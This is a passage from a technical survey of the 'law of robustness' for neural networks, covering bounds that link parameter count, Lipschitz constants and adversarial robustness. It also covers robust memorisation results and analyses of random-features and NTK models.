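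For the same reason, the law isn't a recommendation to fit noise with a large model. Any model that fits noisy labels exactly has a gap of at least σ², whatever its size, and using a larger model can only make the fit smoother.

### A smooth fit can still fail on new inputs

The law gives a necessary condition for one way of being robust. If a model fits noisy data with too few parameters, its Lipschitz constant L must be large, and a large L can't guarantee a wide safe radius around the training points. Shrinking all the scores doesn't widen this radius. If the model outputs s times each coin-flip label for some small s, its training error is about 2s below the noise level, so the lower bound on L shrinks in proportion to s. The guaranteed radius s/L still can't exceed order √(p/(nd)).

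A large L doesn't by itself make a classifier vulnerable, but von Berg and colleagues prove a version of the law that directly limits the average distance to the decision boundary.

Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. The constructions show that a smooth fit exists by building one by hand from all the data points, but gradient descent may settle on a much steeper function. Even a smooth fit may be useless away from the training set. In the example with 10,000 points, the bumps have a radius of about ½, while a new random point is typically about 1.1 from its nearest training point, so the function is zero at almost every new input. It has about nd parameters, a Lipschitz constant of about 2 and a safe radius of ½ around every training point, but it classifies new data no better than guessing, even when the labels follow a simple pattern with only a little noise.

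## How far does the law of robustness hold when its assumptions are relaxed?

The proof of the law assumes that the weights are bounded, the inputs satisfy isoperimetry, the examples are independent, the model outputs a single number and the labels contain noise. Image classifiers break some of these assumptions, for example by choosing among several labels, and it is unclear whether photographs satisfy isoperimetry. Dropping an assumption can leave the law intact, weaken it or make it false.

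### Weights of any size

Some limit on the weights is necessary because a single real number can store unlimited information. Bubeck and Sellke point out that one parameter could index a list of all smooth functions, up to a small error. They then build a three-layer network that works in much the same way:

1. The signs of an input's d coordinates divide the sphere into 2^d cells. Removing a thin strip along every border between cells takes away at most a tenth of the sphere.
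2. There are 2^(2^d) ways to label the cells +1 or −1. The strips keep the cells apart, so for each labelling some function matches it outside the strips with a Lipschitz constant L of about 100·d^1.5.
3. By the Kolmogorov–Arnold theorem, sums and compositions of one-variable functions can represent any continuous function. Each function from step 2 is therefore a two-layer network with its own activation, and one very complicated activation can contain all of these activations.
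4. A third layer has a single free parameter, a, whose value selects one function from the list.

If n is at most 2^d/100, then with high probability at least three quarters of the training points are outside the strips and alone in their cells. Some value of a fits the labels of all these points, even if the labels are coin flips. At d = 40, this works for 11 billion training points with an L of about 25,000, whereas the law for p = 1 would require an L of about 660,000, ignoring constants and logarithms. But a has to range up to 2^(2^40), a number with about 330 billion digits.

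Those digits explain the violation because the full bound contains Q, the parameter count including its logarithmic factors, and Q grows with the logarithm of the largest allowed weight. Here Q is about 0.7 × 2^d, which is more than n, so √(nd/Q) is below 1.

The counterexample matters little in practice, because computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits. A network with p weights of 32 bits can represent at most 2^(32p) functions. Bubeck and Sellke's theorem for finite classes then applies, and the natural log of the class size is at most about 22p, however large the weights are. The counterexample also requires an activation that Bubeck and Sellke can't describe explicitly, and they leave open whether three-layer ReLU networks can violate the law.

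### Kinks in two-layer networks

The law holds for two-layer networks even when their weights are unbounded, at least with ReLU and other piecewise-linear activations. Shmalo proves that if a two-layer ReLU network with m neurons fits the data to η below the noise level, its Lipschitz constant L is at least of order η√(n/(m·log(mnd/η))). For n = 10,000, d = 100, m = 100 and η = 1, the logarithm lowers the bound from the conjectured 10 to about 2.3, ignoring constants.

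Where the original proof puts a grid over the weights, Shmalo uses a grid of functions. A ReLU neuron is flat on one side of a hyperplane and has a constant slope on the other, which puts a kink in the function along that hyperplane. Let α be the change in slope at the kink. Shmalo first merges neurons that share a hyperplane and removes those whose kinks lie outside the input region. If that region is a ball, every remaining kink has |α| ≤ 2L:

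1. Two different hyperplanes overlap in at most a thin slice of each, so the kink's hyperplane contains a point that lies on no other kink.
2. Near that point, all the other neurons are linear. Moving straight across the hyperplane therefore changes the function's slope from some value β to β + α.
3. Both slopes lie between −L and L, so they differ by at most 2L.

Using large weights that cancel each other doesn't avoid this limit. Two neurons with slopes of 10,000 and −10,000 on the same hyperplane cancel out completely. If their hyperplanes are slightly apart, the function has a slope of about 10,000 in the gap. Every smooth function in the class can therefore be described with bounded numbers, whatever weights produced it, and the rest of the original proof still works. A similar limit holds on spheres in three or more dimensions. It fails on a circle, because a line crosses a circle at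 only two points and other kinks can cancel the change in slope at both.

Shmalo doesn't remove the logarithm, but it no longer depends on n when n is at least of order md²·log(md). Smooth activations are also a problem because the difference between two almost identical smooth neurons, divided by their small offset h, can stay smooth while its weights grow like 1/h. For networks with one, two or three neurons, Shmalo proves the conjecture for every Lipschitz activation in certain ranges of n and d, but most cases with wider networks remain open.

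It is also unknown whether networks with far fewer than n neurons can be as smooth as the bound allows. Shmalo trained networks on 192 points in 24 dimensions with a penalty that favoured smoothness. When the number of neurons increased from 24 to 384, the estimated L fell only from 5.5 to 4.8, while √(n/m) fell from 2.8 to 0.7. The training may have missed smoother networks.

### Inputs without isoperimetry

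In *A Law of Robustness Beyond Isoperimetry*, Wu, Huang and Zhang assume only that the inputs lie in a ball of radius 1 and prove a lower bound on L of order η√(n/p), without the factor √d. A function with Lipschitz constant L varies by at most 2L across the ball, so its typical deviation from the mean is at most of order L. Isoperimetry would limit this deviation to order L√(c/d), and this difference accounts for the missing √d.

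No proof could keep that factor for every distribution. Suppose the inputs are 10,000 random points on a unit sphere inside a 20-dimensional subspace of a 784-dimensional space. The closest two are typically about 0.45 apart, so the bump construction fits any ±1 labels with an L of about 4.4. The construction needs only 21 stored numbers per point instead of 785, because the inputs vary in only 20 dimensions.

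The √(n/p) bound is also close to trivial. Any function that takes the values +1 and −1 in this ball has an L of at least 1, and the bound can't be much above 1 when a fit below the noise level is possible. Peter's result shows that such a fit is unlikely unless Q is above nη²/1,024. Wu and colleagues' explicit bound is (η/32)·√(n/Q), which equals 1 at that value of Q and falls as Q grows, apart from small differences in the logarithms. von Berg and colleagues likewise conclude that a useful law needs some restriction on the inputs.

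Wu and colleagues' bound is weaker than the two-layer conjecture by a factor of √d, although they describe it as a proof of the conjecture for weights of polynomial size. The conjecture has √(n/m), where m is the number of neurons, while their bound has √(n/p), and p is about md. They also suggest that about n parameters may be enough for a smooth fit on general data. Their bound doesn't rule this out, but a weak lower bound isn't evidence that such a fit exists.

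### More data can make a smooth fit impossible

Wu and colleagues' other bound holds for models of any size. L must be at least of order η·n^(1/d), which grows with the amount of data. A ball has room for only a limited number of well-separated points, so as n grows, the distance between neighbours shrinks to order n^(−1/d) or less. Label noise gives some neighbours different labels, and a function that fits both has to change by a fixed amount over a shrinking distance. More parameters can't help, because the training points are too close together.

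When the dimension d is high, n^(1/d) grows very slowly with the number of points n. For 60,000 points in 784 dimensions, it is only 1.01, and it doesn't reach 2 until there are about 10²³⁶ points. In 10 dimensions, 60,000 points already give 3.0. The explicit bound requires far more points, because its constants allow it to exceed 1 only when n is above 768^d.

More data does this harm only if the model fits the noise. A model that fits the data only down to the noise level can average conflicting labels, and more data improves the average. Wu and colleagues suggest training on less data, or padding the inputs with extra coordinates to spread them out. Either could make the noise easier to fit smoothly, but random padding adds no information about the image, and less data makes a robust classifier harder to identify, as in the Gaussian-cloud model.

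### The cost of Peter's four extensions

Peter relaxes one assumption at a time and keeps the rate √(nd/Q), but some extensions cover only a narrow range of model sizes.

One extension allows heavier tails, where the probability of a large deviation falls like e^(−t) instead of e^(−t²), as long as Q is at most 61n. It covers suitably scaled log-concave inputs, whose density has a concave logarithm, such as uniform distributions on convex shapes. For these inputs, the bound on L is also weaker by a factor of about √(log d).

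The limit on Q is the more serious restriction. With a logarithmic factor of 23, as in the earlier example, it allows only about 2.6 parameters per training example, so the theorem doesn't cover models with about nd parameters, where a smooth fit becomes possible, unless d is very small. Peter proves that some limit of this kind is necessary. Bubeck and Sellke had already suggested a weaker bound of order n√d/p for a similar class of inputs. When Q is at most 61n, √(nd/Q) is at most eight times n√d/Q, so the improvement is at most a constant factor.

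For a mixture of several kinds of input, Bubeck and Sellke's theorem uses the isoperimetry constant c of the least concentrated kind. Peter uses the weighted average of the constants. If 99% of inputs have c = 1 and 1% have c = 100, the bound on L falls by a factor of 1.4 instead of 10. Peter's result requires a sample large enough to contain the kinds in typical proportions, and labels that depend only on the input, not on the kind it came from.

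Classifiers usually output one score for each of K classes. Peter proves that the usual rate holds for the square root of the sum of the scores' squared Lipschitz constants. For the Lipschitz constant of the whole output vector, the lower bound is smaller by a factor of √K, which is about 32 for 1,000 classes. This factor disappears if the noise is independent of the input.

*A direct proof of a unified law of robustness for Bregman divergence losses* (Das, Batra and Srivastava, 2025) covers a family of losses that includes squared error and relative entropy. According to Peter, its bound for vector outputs is weaker by a factor of K instead of √K, and the number of examples the bound requires grows like K³. For single outputs, Bubeck and Sellke's generalization bound already applies to any bounded loss that changes no faster than the prediction.

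The last extension is for inputs that depend on each other, such as successive frames of a video. Peter models them as a stationary Markov chain, in which each input depends only on the one before, and assumes that the labels are independent once the inputs are known. The rate stays the same, but the theorem requires Q to be at most nη√γ/2,709, where γ is between 0 and 1 and is larger when the influence of past inputs fades faster. Even with γ = 1 and η = 0.1, this requires at least 27,000 examples per parameter, so with these constants the theorem doesn't apply to any overparameterised model.

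### Distance to the decision boundary

A classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so it has no finite Lipschitz constant. The underlying scores can have one, but it depends on their scale. Von Berg and colleagues replace the Lipschitz constant with S, the average ℓ2 distance from a new input to the nearest input with a different label.

Their main theorem covers two classes, isoperimetric inputs and a finite set of classifiers. Let p be the logarithm of the number of classifiers in the set, which is proportional to the number of parameters when every weight has fixed precision, and suppose p ≥ n. Also suppose that every classifier in the set has a true error of at least R*, which is above zero. A classifier whose training error is well below R* then has an S of at most order:

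- p/(n√d) in general;
- √(p/(nd)) if the region with label +1 contains its own boundary and the input space is connected.

For n = 10,000, d = 100 and p = 100,000, these limits are 1 and 0.32, ignoring constants. The general bound allows a constant S at about n√d parameters, while the sharper one requires about nd parameters, as in the original law.

The proof of the sharper bound replaces the classifier with a smooth function. This function is the distance from x to the boundary, given the sign of x's label, divided by S/2 and clipped to between −1 and 1. Its Lipschitz constant is 2/S, and it agrees with the classifier except within S/2 of the boundary. The unsigned distance is also smooth and has mean S, so isoperimetry limits the share of inputs this close to the boundary to 2·exp(−dS²/(8c)). The original argument then applies with L = 2/S.

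The extra conditions are probably unnecessary. They ensure that the signed distance has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but without them the constant is still at most 2. If x and x′ have different labels, each is within ‖x − x′‖ of a point with the other label, so their signed distances differ by at most 2‖x − x′‖. Dropping the conditions therefore changes the bound only by a constant factor.

When weights can take any value, a tiny change in them can flip every label. For example, the scores 0.001·tanh(x) and −0.001·tanh(x) are almost equal but have opposite signs everywhere except at x = 0. For such models, von Berg and colleagues instead bound the average safe radius, the average of |score|/L. This average is never greater than S, so an upper bound on it doesn't give one on S.

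A large S also doesn't mean that the training points are far from the decision boundary. Suppose a classifier outputs +1 everywhere except in tiny balls around the training points with label −1. For 10,000 points with coin-flip labels in 100 dimensions, a new input is typically about 1.1 from the nearest ball, so S is about 1.1. Yet half of the training points, those labeled −1, are almost on the boundary. Describing this classifier takes on the order of nd numbers, in line with the sharper bound.

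A law of this kind fails for some averages of the gradient. Bubeck and Sellke note that a function can fit noisy data even though its average squared gradient is exponentially small. It can do so with narrow bumps, which are steep but take up almost none of the space in high dimension.

### Wider networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Von Berg and colleagues measured S on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in fully connected networks with four or eight hidden layers and widths from 128 to 2,048. They also tested convolutional networks with widths from 128 to 1,024 on CIFAR-10, and networks with step-function activations, whose scores are discontinuous, on MNIST. They trained each network to at least 99% training accuracy and excluded an eight-layer network of width 128 that hadn't reached this after 400 epochs.

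To estimate S, they ran several ℓ2 attacks with budgets from 0.01 to 2 and recorded the smallest successful change, or 2 if every attack failed. The attacks succeeded on more than 90% of inputs. The estimate rose with width and then levelled off, including in the networks with step functions. Test accuracy on CIFAR-10 was only about 50%, far below that of the best available classifiers.

Widening the eight-layer CIFAR-10 networks from 256 to 2,048 raises their parameter count from about 1.2 million to 36 million, still below the nd of 154 million. The sharper upper bound on S rises by a factor of about 5.3. The experiments don't test the formula, because an upper bound is consistent with any smaller increase in S, or with none. Attacks can also miss the nearest point on the boundary, which makes S look larger than it is.

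In another experiment on 784-dimensional Gaussian data, S again rose with width and levelled off when the variance was small. When the variance was large, S eventually fell as the networks got wider. Von Berg and colleagues connect the fall to the weaker concentration of the data, but the law can't explain it, because its upper limit on S becomes looser as c grows.

### Pruned networks

Bubeck and Sellke also prove a version for networks that keep at most s of their p weights. In the bound, s replaces p, and each remaining weight adds log p to account for the choice of which weights to keep. The effective parameter count of Kumar, Luo and Sellke (2024) refines this by counting only the information that choice carries about the data.

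The refinement makes little difference in the explicit bound when each weight stores many bits. In the earlier example of pruning a million weights to 50,000, with a logarithmic factor of 23, the remaining weights contribute 1.15 million to Q, and the choice of which to keep adds at most about 0.2 million. Even a choice tailored completely to the data lowers the bound on L by only about 8%. The choice matters more when each remaining weight stores only a few bits.

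### Why the labels have to be noisy

The original proof assumes a model whose training error is below the noise level σ². Without noise, σ² is zero and no model can meet this assumption. The law would also be false for models that fit noiseless data exactly. For example, if the label is the input's first coordinate, a one-parameter linear model fits any number of examples with Lipschitz constant L = 1.

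A little label noise is enough for the law to apply again, as in the earlier example with 10% of the labels flipped. Wu and colleagues cite an estimate that about 3.3% of the data in the most-cited datasets is inaccurate or mislabelled. If a random 3.3% of ±1 labels were flipped, the bound for an exact fit would be 36% of its value for coin-flip labels. Real labelling errors may contribute less to the bound than random flips, because if annotators always mistake one breed of dog for another, a model can learn the mistake as part of the pattern.

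Bubeck and Sellke cite a theorem by Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019) that does not assume random noise. It shows that if a class of functions can robustly fit every labelling of every well-separated set of n inputs, its VC dimension is at least of order nd. A model that only has to fit the actual labels of one dataset could be much smaller. Bubeck and Sellke think versions of the law might hold without noise, but that proving them would require studying which functions training finds, as well as which functions the model can represent.

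| Assumption relaxed | Result | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bounded weights, three layers | One huge parameter breaks the law (Bubeck and Sellke) | Proved for a special activation; open for ReLU |
| Bounded weights, two layers | L at least order √(n/m), up to one logarithm (Shmalo) | Proved for piecewise-linear activations; mostly open for smooth ones |
| Isoperimetry | L at least order √(n/p), and n^(1/d) at any model size (Wu and colleagues) | Proved, but the first is nearly trivial and the second needs n exponential in d |
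| Gaussian-type tails | Same rate, with a √(log d) loss for log-concave inputs (Peter) | Proved for Q up to 61n |
| One kind of input | Average c replaces the worst c (Peter) | Proved if labels depend only on the input |
| Single output | Loss of √K at most (Peter) | Proved for squared error |
| Squared error | Law for Bregman losses (Das, Batra and Srivastava) | Proved, with a loss of K for vector outputs |
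| Independent examples | Same rate for Markov chains (Peter) | Proved only for models with far fewer parameters than examples |
| Smooth outputs | S at most order √(p/(nd)) (von Berg and colleagues) | Proved for finite classes; with continuous weights, only for the average safe radius |
| Fixed set of weights | Effective count replaces p (Kumar, Luo and Sellke) | Proved, up to logarithms |
| Noisy labels | VC dimension at least order nd (Gao, Cai and colleagues) | Proved for classes that fit every labelling; the original law fails without noise |

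## How large must a network be to be robust on inputs it has not seen?

The law of robustness sets a minimum size for models that fit noisy training labels smoothly. But robust error is measured on new inputs, where a smooth fit can be useless. The sum of bumps is an extreme example because it is zero almost everywhere, but isoperimetry restricts every smooth function in a similar way.

### Smooth functions are nearly constant on new inputs

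Suppose f has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and fits coin-flip labels of +1 and −1 at n random points on a unit sphere in 1,000 dimensions. By isoperimetry with c = 1, the probability that f differs from its mean by more than ½ at a new input is at most 5 × 10⁻¹⁴. The function differs from its mean by that much near many of the training points, but a ball of radius ¼ around a point covers less than 10⁻⁶⁰⁰ of the sphere, so f stays within ½ of its mean at a typical new input for any realistic number of training points.

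A nearly constant score can still have the right sign. If the true label is the sign of the first coordinate, f(x) = x₁ makes no mistakes and has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its typical score and typical safe radius are both only about 0.03. A larger model couldn't do much better, because the sphere theorem limits every classifier when two equally common classes divide a single sphere.

If each class has its own isoperimetric distribution, however, near-constancy helps, because a function can stay close to the correct value on almost all of each class. For example, two Gaussian clouds might be centred at u and −u, where u has length 1 and the noise has variance 1/d in each coordinate. The function f(x) = u·x then has a mean of +1 on one cloud and −1 on the other. At d = 1,000, it typically deviates from these means by 0.03, and its robust error under an ℓ2 budget of ½ is about 10⁻⁵⁶.

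Bubeck and Sellke's theorem covers such mixtures because its proof compares f with its mean on each component separately. The theorem has to limit the number of components because, if every training point had its own, f could match each noisy label with a different constant without being steep within any component.

Suppose someone flips 10% of the training labels in the two-cloud example. Fitting the flipped labels smoothly still takes about nd parameters. But the linear function u·x, which has only d parameters, does not fit the flipped labels and is almost perfectly robust on new inputs. Low robust test error therefore does not require the law's nd parameters, and Bubeck and Sellke leave open how the law relates to robust test error.

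### An attempt to connect the law to test error

*Does Order Matter* (Mandal, Varadarajan and colleagues, 2026) studies this problem using squared error. A perturbation of size ε changes the output of an L-Lipschitz function by at most Lε, so if the ordinary training error is E, the robust training error is at most (√E + Lε)². The robust test error can't be below the noise level σ². If E is below σ² and Lε is small enough, the robust test error must therefore be larger than the robust training error.

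With 10% of ±1 labels flipped, σ² is 0.36. A model that fits these labels exactly with L = 2 has a robust training error of at most 0.04 at ε = 0.1, but its expected robust test error is at least 0.36.

Mandal and colleagues then use the gap to derive a lower bound on L. Within the perturbation ball around x, the squared error is greatest where f reaches its maximum or minimum. Both values are L-Lipschitz functions of x, so the Rademacher complexity of the robust loss is at most twice that of the ordinary loss. Combined with the known complexity of Lipschitz functions, this shows that L is at least of order n^(1/d), the same rate that Wu and colleagues had proved without an adversary.

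This result doesn't show how large a robust network must be. The number of parameters p doesn't appear in the bound, and n^(1/d) is close to 1 for high-dimensional data. The gap also comes entirely from the label noise, so a model that memorised the flipped labels but gave every attacked test input its true label would have the same kind of gap.

An early version of the paper included an MNIST experiment that varied n from 1,000 to 10,000 and p from about 25,000 to 2.4 million. It estimated L as the steepest slope between any two training images, and this estimate grew like n^0.16 · p^0.03. Mandal and colleagues took this as closer to n^(1/d), with an effective dimension of 10, than to √(nd/p), which would fall as p increased.

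The way they estimated L could explain the result by itself. They squeezed the outputs between −1 and 1, so the steepest slope depends heavily on how close the nearest differently labelled images are. In 10 dimensions, the smallest distance among n random points shrinks like n^(−0.2), whatever the network's size. The slope between two training images can also be far below the true Lipschitz constant. A later version of the paper omits the experiment and presents the theory as a step towards solving the problem.

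### Labelling whole balls correctly

A more direct requirement, called robust memorisation, is that the network gives the correct label everywhere within the budget ε of each training point. It doesn't involve label noise or a Lipschitz constant. Let h be half the distance between the two closest training points with different labels, and let ρ = ε/h. A continuous function can meet the requirement only if ρ is below 1, because otherwise the balls of radius ε around those two points touch or overlap.

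A network that only has to fit the data points, not the balls around them, can be very small. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2021), in *On the Optimal Memorization Power of ReLU Neural Networks*, proved that √n parameters, up to logarithmic factors, can fit n labels. Networks this small use far fewer than the usual one parameter per label because each weight stores many bits. They also proved that any network with substantially fewer than n parameters needs weights this precise.

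Robust memorisation needs more capacity. The lower bound of order nd on the VC dimension, which Gao, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Convergence of Adversarial Training in Overparametrized Neural Networks*, proved, compares with order n log n for plain memorisation. Kim, Moon and Yun (2025), in *The Cost of Robustness*, worked out how the bound depends on ρ. A simple version of the argument shows where the factor of d comes from:

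1. Take k test points, each at distance 1 from the origin along its own axis, and choose any labelling of them with +1s and −1s.
2. Let s be the list of those k labels, treated as a point in space. Put a training point labelled +1 at s and one labelled −1 at −s. They are 2√k apart, so h = √k.
3. The distance from s to a test point labelled +1 is √(k − 1), and the same holds for −s and the test points labelled −1. If the balls have this radius, each test point lies in the ball with its own label.
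4. A network that labels both balls correctly therefore labels all k test points as chosen. Since the labelling was arbitrary, the class shatters k points using only two training points.
5. Repeating this with n/2 pairs in distant parts of the space shatters nk/2 points.

The radius in step 3 corresponds to ρ = √(1 − 1/k), so k can be as large as 1/(1 − ρ²), up to a maximum of d. To get the full factor of d for MNIST, ρ must be about 0.9994, so the balls almost touch. At ρ = 0.9, k is only 5. The bound of order nd therefore applies to budgets near the largest possible.

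A network's VC dimension can also exceed its number of parameters, p. The VC dimension of a deep ReLU network can grow like p², so a VC dimension of nd guarantees only that p is at least of order √(nd). For MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, √(nd) is about 6,900, while nd is 47 million. At a fixed depth, the VC dimension grows only like p log p, so the lower bound on p rises to nd, up to a logarithmic factor.

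### Networks that memorise robustly

Li, Jin and colleagues (2022), in *Why Robust Generalization in Deep Learning is Difficult*, proved that nd parameters, up to logarithmic factors, are enough for ρ below ½. Yu, Gao and Zhang (2024), in *Optimal Robust Memorization with ReLU Neural Networks*, extended this to every ρ below 1 for ℓ∞ budgets. Their network computes a score for each training point. The score equals the point's label, a positive integer, throughout the ball around that point. It decreases outside the ball and is zero in every ball with a different label. The network outputs the highest score.

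For MNIST, this network has 565 million nonzero weights and 120,001 layers. Its weights grow without limit as ρ approaches 1, because the scores must fall to zero across an ever narrower gap. For two classes, Yu and colleagues avoid this growth with a construction that uses about log d times as many parameters.

Kim and colleagues count zero weights too, as people usually do when they report a network's size. By this count, the construction of Yu and colleagues needs order nd² parameters, or about 660 billion for MNIST. The bounds that Kim and colleagues prove for ℓ2 budgets give the following figures for MNIST's n and d, ignoring constants and logarithms:

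| ρ | Parameters needed in the worst case | Parameters that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁷ | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 0.007 | 1,100 | 27,000 |
| 0.1 | 7,200 | 3.7 million |
| 0.5 | 155,000 | 2.3 billion |
| 0.99 | 605,000 | 35 billion |

In the first row, robustness does not require a larger network. In the second row, the network may still make errors on an arbitrarily small share of each ball, and an adversary could find them. In the last three rows, the bounds are so far apart that they hardly determine the required size. Kim and colleagues report that the two bounds match at every ρ, up to logarithms, when d is comparable to n or larger, but MNIST does not meet this condition because it has 77 times as many images as pixels.

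Most of the lower bound at larger ρ comes from the width of the first layer. Suppose the origin has one label and the d points at distance 1 along the axes have the other. The output of a first layer with m neurons depends on the input along only m directions, so two inputs that differ only in directions perpendicular to these produce the same output. When the d axis points are projected onto the m directions, their squared lengths add up to at most m, so at least one projection has length at most √(m/d). If ρ exceeds this length, the balls around that point and the origin contain two inputs for which the network gives the same output, even though they need different labels. The width m must therefore be at least ρ²d, which is 196 for MNIST at ρ = 0.5.

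The matching construction first projects the data onto about ρ²d random directions. Projection shrinks the distances between points but not the radius of the balls, so projecting onto fewer directions would make the balls overlap.

Egosi, Yehudai and Shamir (2025) prove in *Logarithmic Width Suffices for Robust Memorization* that a width of order log n is enough for a budget that doesn't shrink as n grows. This is compatible with a width of ρ²d because in ℓ2 their guarantee requires ρ to be below about 1/√d, which keeps ρ²d below about 1. With a fixed width k, the guaranteed budget shrinks like n^(−2/(k−6)). At n = 60,000 this factor is 0.03 for k = 12, the width of Vardi and colleagues' network, and 0.37 for k = 28.

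Egosi and colleagues also prove that the width must grow like log n if the budget stays fixed. The constants make this lower bound very weak at practical sizes. For 60,000 points, it rules out only networks of width 1 or 2.

### Well-separated classes

Robust memorisation concerns only the training set. Robustness on all the inputs that a data source can produce is possible only if the classes are far enough apart. Yang and colleagues (2020) measured the distances between classes in image datasets. According to Li and colleagues' summary, they found that different classes tend to be well separated and that the usual perturbation budgets are often much smaller than the distance between them.

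If every point of class A is at least 2h from every point of class B, a simple formula gives a robust classifier:

f(x) = (distance to B − distance to A) / (distance to B + distance to A).

The function equals +1 on A and −1 on B, has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1/h, and withstands any perturbation smaller than h. Yang and colleagues concluded from their version of this result that a classifier can be both robust and accurate on such data, and that the poor results are due to existing training algorithms.

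The measurements are evidence that a robust classifier exists, although a finite dataset may miss images that lie closer together. They are less help in finding one, because the formula needs the distance from x to every possible cat and every possible dog. If it uses only the training images, it gives x the label of the nearest one, and a new picture of a cat may well be closer to a training picture of a dog. Even if every possible cat and dog were known, a network might need a very large number of parameters to represent the formula.

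### When robust test error takes exponential size

Li and colleagues prove that separation alone doesn't keep the network small. Some pairs of separated sets need networks of size exponential in d even for zero standard error. Since ordinary networks do classify images well, this result probably says little about real data. Their main theorem therefore considers classes that a flat boundary separates, for which a linear classifier with d + 1 parameters has no standard error. The argument for ℓ∞ budgets goes as follows:

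1. Place a grid of points in the first d − 1 coordinates, with K = 1/(2h) values for each coordinate. This gives N = K^(d−1) points that are at least 2h apart.
2. Give each point a label, in any way at all. Set the last coordinate slightly above ½ for one label and slightly below ½ for the other. The last coordinate now reveals every label.
3. Make this offset smaller than the budget. An adversary can then move any point to a height of exactly ½, so a robust classifier has to recognise the label from the grid position alone.
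4. Suppose networks with M parameters could do this for every labelling. A single architecture with order M³ parameters could contain all of them, and it would shatter the N grid points at height ½.
5. The VC dimension of a network is at most polynomial in its number of parameters, so M has to be exponential in d.

The networks must still be large even if they are allowed some errors. If each network may be wrong on 10% of the points, an averaging argument shows that the networks still produce at least 1.26^N of the 1.41^N possible labellings on some half of the grid, so their VC dimension is at least 0.05N. For h = 0.1 and d = 784, the theorem's lower bound is of order 10⁹¹ parameters, ignoring constants. Since the offset in step 2 can be arbitrarily small, a similar construction works for any positive budget below h.

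The theorem shows that at least one labelling of the grid needs a network this large. Some other labellings need only a linear classifier. For example, if the label depends only on whether the first coordinate exceeds ½, a linear classifier that uses this coordinate withstands any ℓ∞ perturbation smaller than 0.1.

Counting implies that most labellings are hard, but a typical labelling is random, unlike the labels of photographs. No learner, however large its model, could learn a random labelling without examples of a large share of the 10⁵⁴⁷ grid points, because the labels at some points give no information about the labels at others.

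### Why both nd and exp(d) can be right

The results give very different sizes because they require correct labels in different places:

| Requirement | Where the labels must be right | Which labellings | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth fit to noise (Bubeck and Sellke) | At n training points, with constant L | Random noise in the labels | At least about nd |
| Robust memorisation (Li and colleagues, Yu and colleagues) | On n balls | Every labelling | About nd nonzero weights are enough |
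| Low robust test error (Li and colleagues) | On most of the balls a data source can produce | The hardest labelling | At least exponential in d |

The last two rows are consistent. In the grid construction, the data source can produce N balls with unrelated labels. Memorising them all with the second row's method would take about Nd parameters, and N is exponential in d. A network with nd parameters can label n of these balls correctly, which is enough for the training set but covers almost none of the test distribution.

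For real images, the required size therefore depends on how much the labels of different regions have in common. The two Gaussian clouds are an easy case because a single direction determines the label robustly, so d parameters are enough.

### Data on a low-dimensional surface

Images may vary along far fewer than d dimensions. Li and colleagues cite evidence that about 10 numbers can describe an MNIST digit. For separated classes on a well-behaved k-dimensional surface, they prove that a network can reach zero robust error with size exponential in k, up to a factor of log d in the exponent. They also prove that in the worst case the size must grow exponentially with k.

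The lower bound is of order (2h√(d/k))^(−k/2). For k = 10 and d = 784, it is below 1 at h = 0.1, which makes it uninformative, and only about 5,700 even at h = 0.01. As far as this theorem goes, a low intrinsic dimension can therefore remove the barrier at the scale of MNIST. But the theorem covers only adversaries that move inputs along the surface, and ordinary attacks can also move them off it.

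Li and colleagues conjecture that accuracy drops sharply between attacked training images and attacked test images because practical networks have limited expressive power. Their theorems show that this could be the cause, but they don't test it on real labels. Uesato and colleagues greatly improved accuracy under attack on CIFAR-10 by adding unlabelled images to the training data. This suggests that too little data is at least part of the cause, since the network trained on fewer images had not reached the limit of what a practical network can express.

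## Does a sufficiently large network become robust when it is trained?

A network with more parameters than training examples can usually fit the same labels with many different settings of its weights. Some of these fits may be robust and others fragile, even if they have the same training loss. Adding parameters makes more fits of both kinds available, so whether the trained network is robust depends on which fit the training rule produces. Theorists have worked out which fit that is for several simple models.

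### Random features and the neural tangent kernel

Bombari, Kiyani and Mondelli (2023), in *Beyond the Universal Law of Robustness*, compare two models in which training reduces to linear least squares.

A **random-features model** is a two-layer network whose first layer keeps its random starting weights. Training adjusts only the second layer, so p is the number of neurons. A **neural tangent kernel (NTK) model** replaces a network with its linear approximation around the starting weights. Its features are the derivatives of the network's output with respect to each weight. Very wide networks train almost like their NTK models if the starting weights have a suitable scale. In both models, gradient descent on the squared error finds the exact fit closest to the starting weights.

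Bombari and colleagues define a model's sensitivity at a new input as the length of the input times the length of the gradient of the model's output with respect to that input. To first order, a perturbation of 1% of the input's length can change the output by up to 1% of the sensitivity. They call a model robust if its sensitivity stays bounded as the problem grows, because the labels have a typical size of 1.

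For a random features model trained on n points in d dimensions, the sensitivity is provably at least of order n^(1/6), however many parameters p the model has. For an NTK model with an even activation, such as x², the sensitivity is at most of order √(nd/p), up to a logarithmic factor. This matches the rate in the law of robustness, so the model becomes robust once p exceeds about nd.

The difference comes mainly from the activation's average slope over standard normal inputs. For an even function, this average is zero because its slopes on either side of zero cancel. The random-features theorem requires a nonzero average, which tanh has. When the average is nonzero, each neuron's output contains a multiple of its linear input, so together the neurons add a linear function of x to the fit.

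Suppose the labels are coin flips, n is below d and inputs have length √d. The weights of this linear function are then roughly proportional to the sum of all yᵢxᵢ, divided by d. Its gradient has length about √(n/d), so the sensitivity is about √n, or 20 for 400 examples, ignoring constants. Adding neurons doesn't reduce the sensitivity, because it strengthens the features' response to the training points and to the new input in the same proportion, so the number of neurons, p, cancels.

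In experiments on Gaussian data, the sensitivity of NTK models with the activation x² kept falling as the models grew, while with tanh it levelled off at a value about ten times higher. The choice of activation made a similar difference for random features models, and a visible difference on pairs of classes from MNIST and CIFAR-10.

The random-features theorem assumes noisy labels and fewer than about d^1.5 training examples, where d is the input dimension. For MNIST's 784 pixels, that limit is about 22,000 examples. The NTK theorem assumes at most on the order of d neurons, so it guarantees robustness only when there are fewer examples than dimensions.

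The robust NTK model may also be of little use in practice, because on a high-dimensional sphere a function this smooth is nearly constant on new inputs, just as the sum of bumps is. With an even activation, the model gives x and −x the same output, so it can't learn the sign of a coordinate.

### Small weights can mean a fragile network

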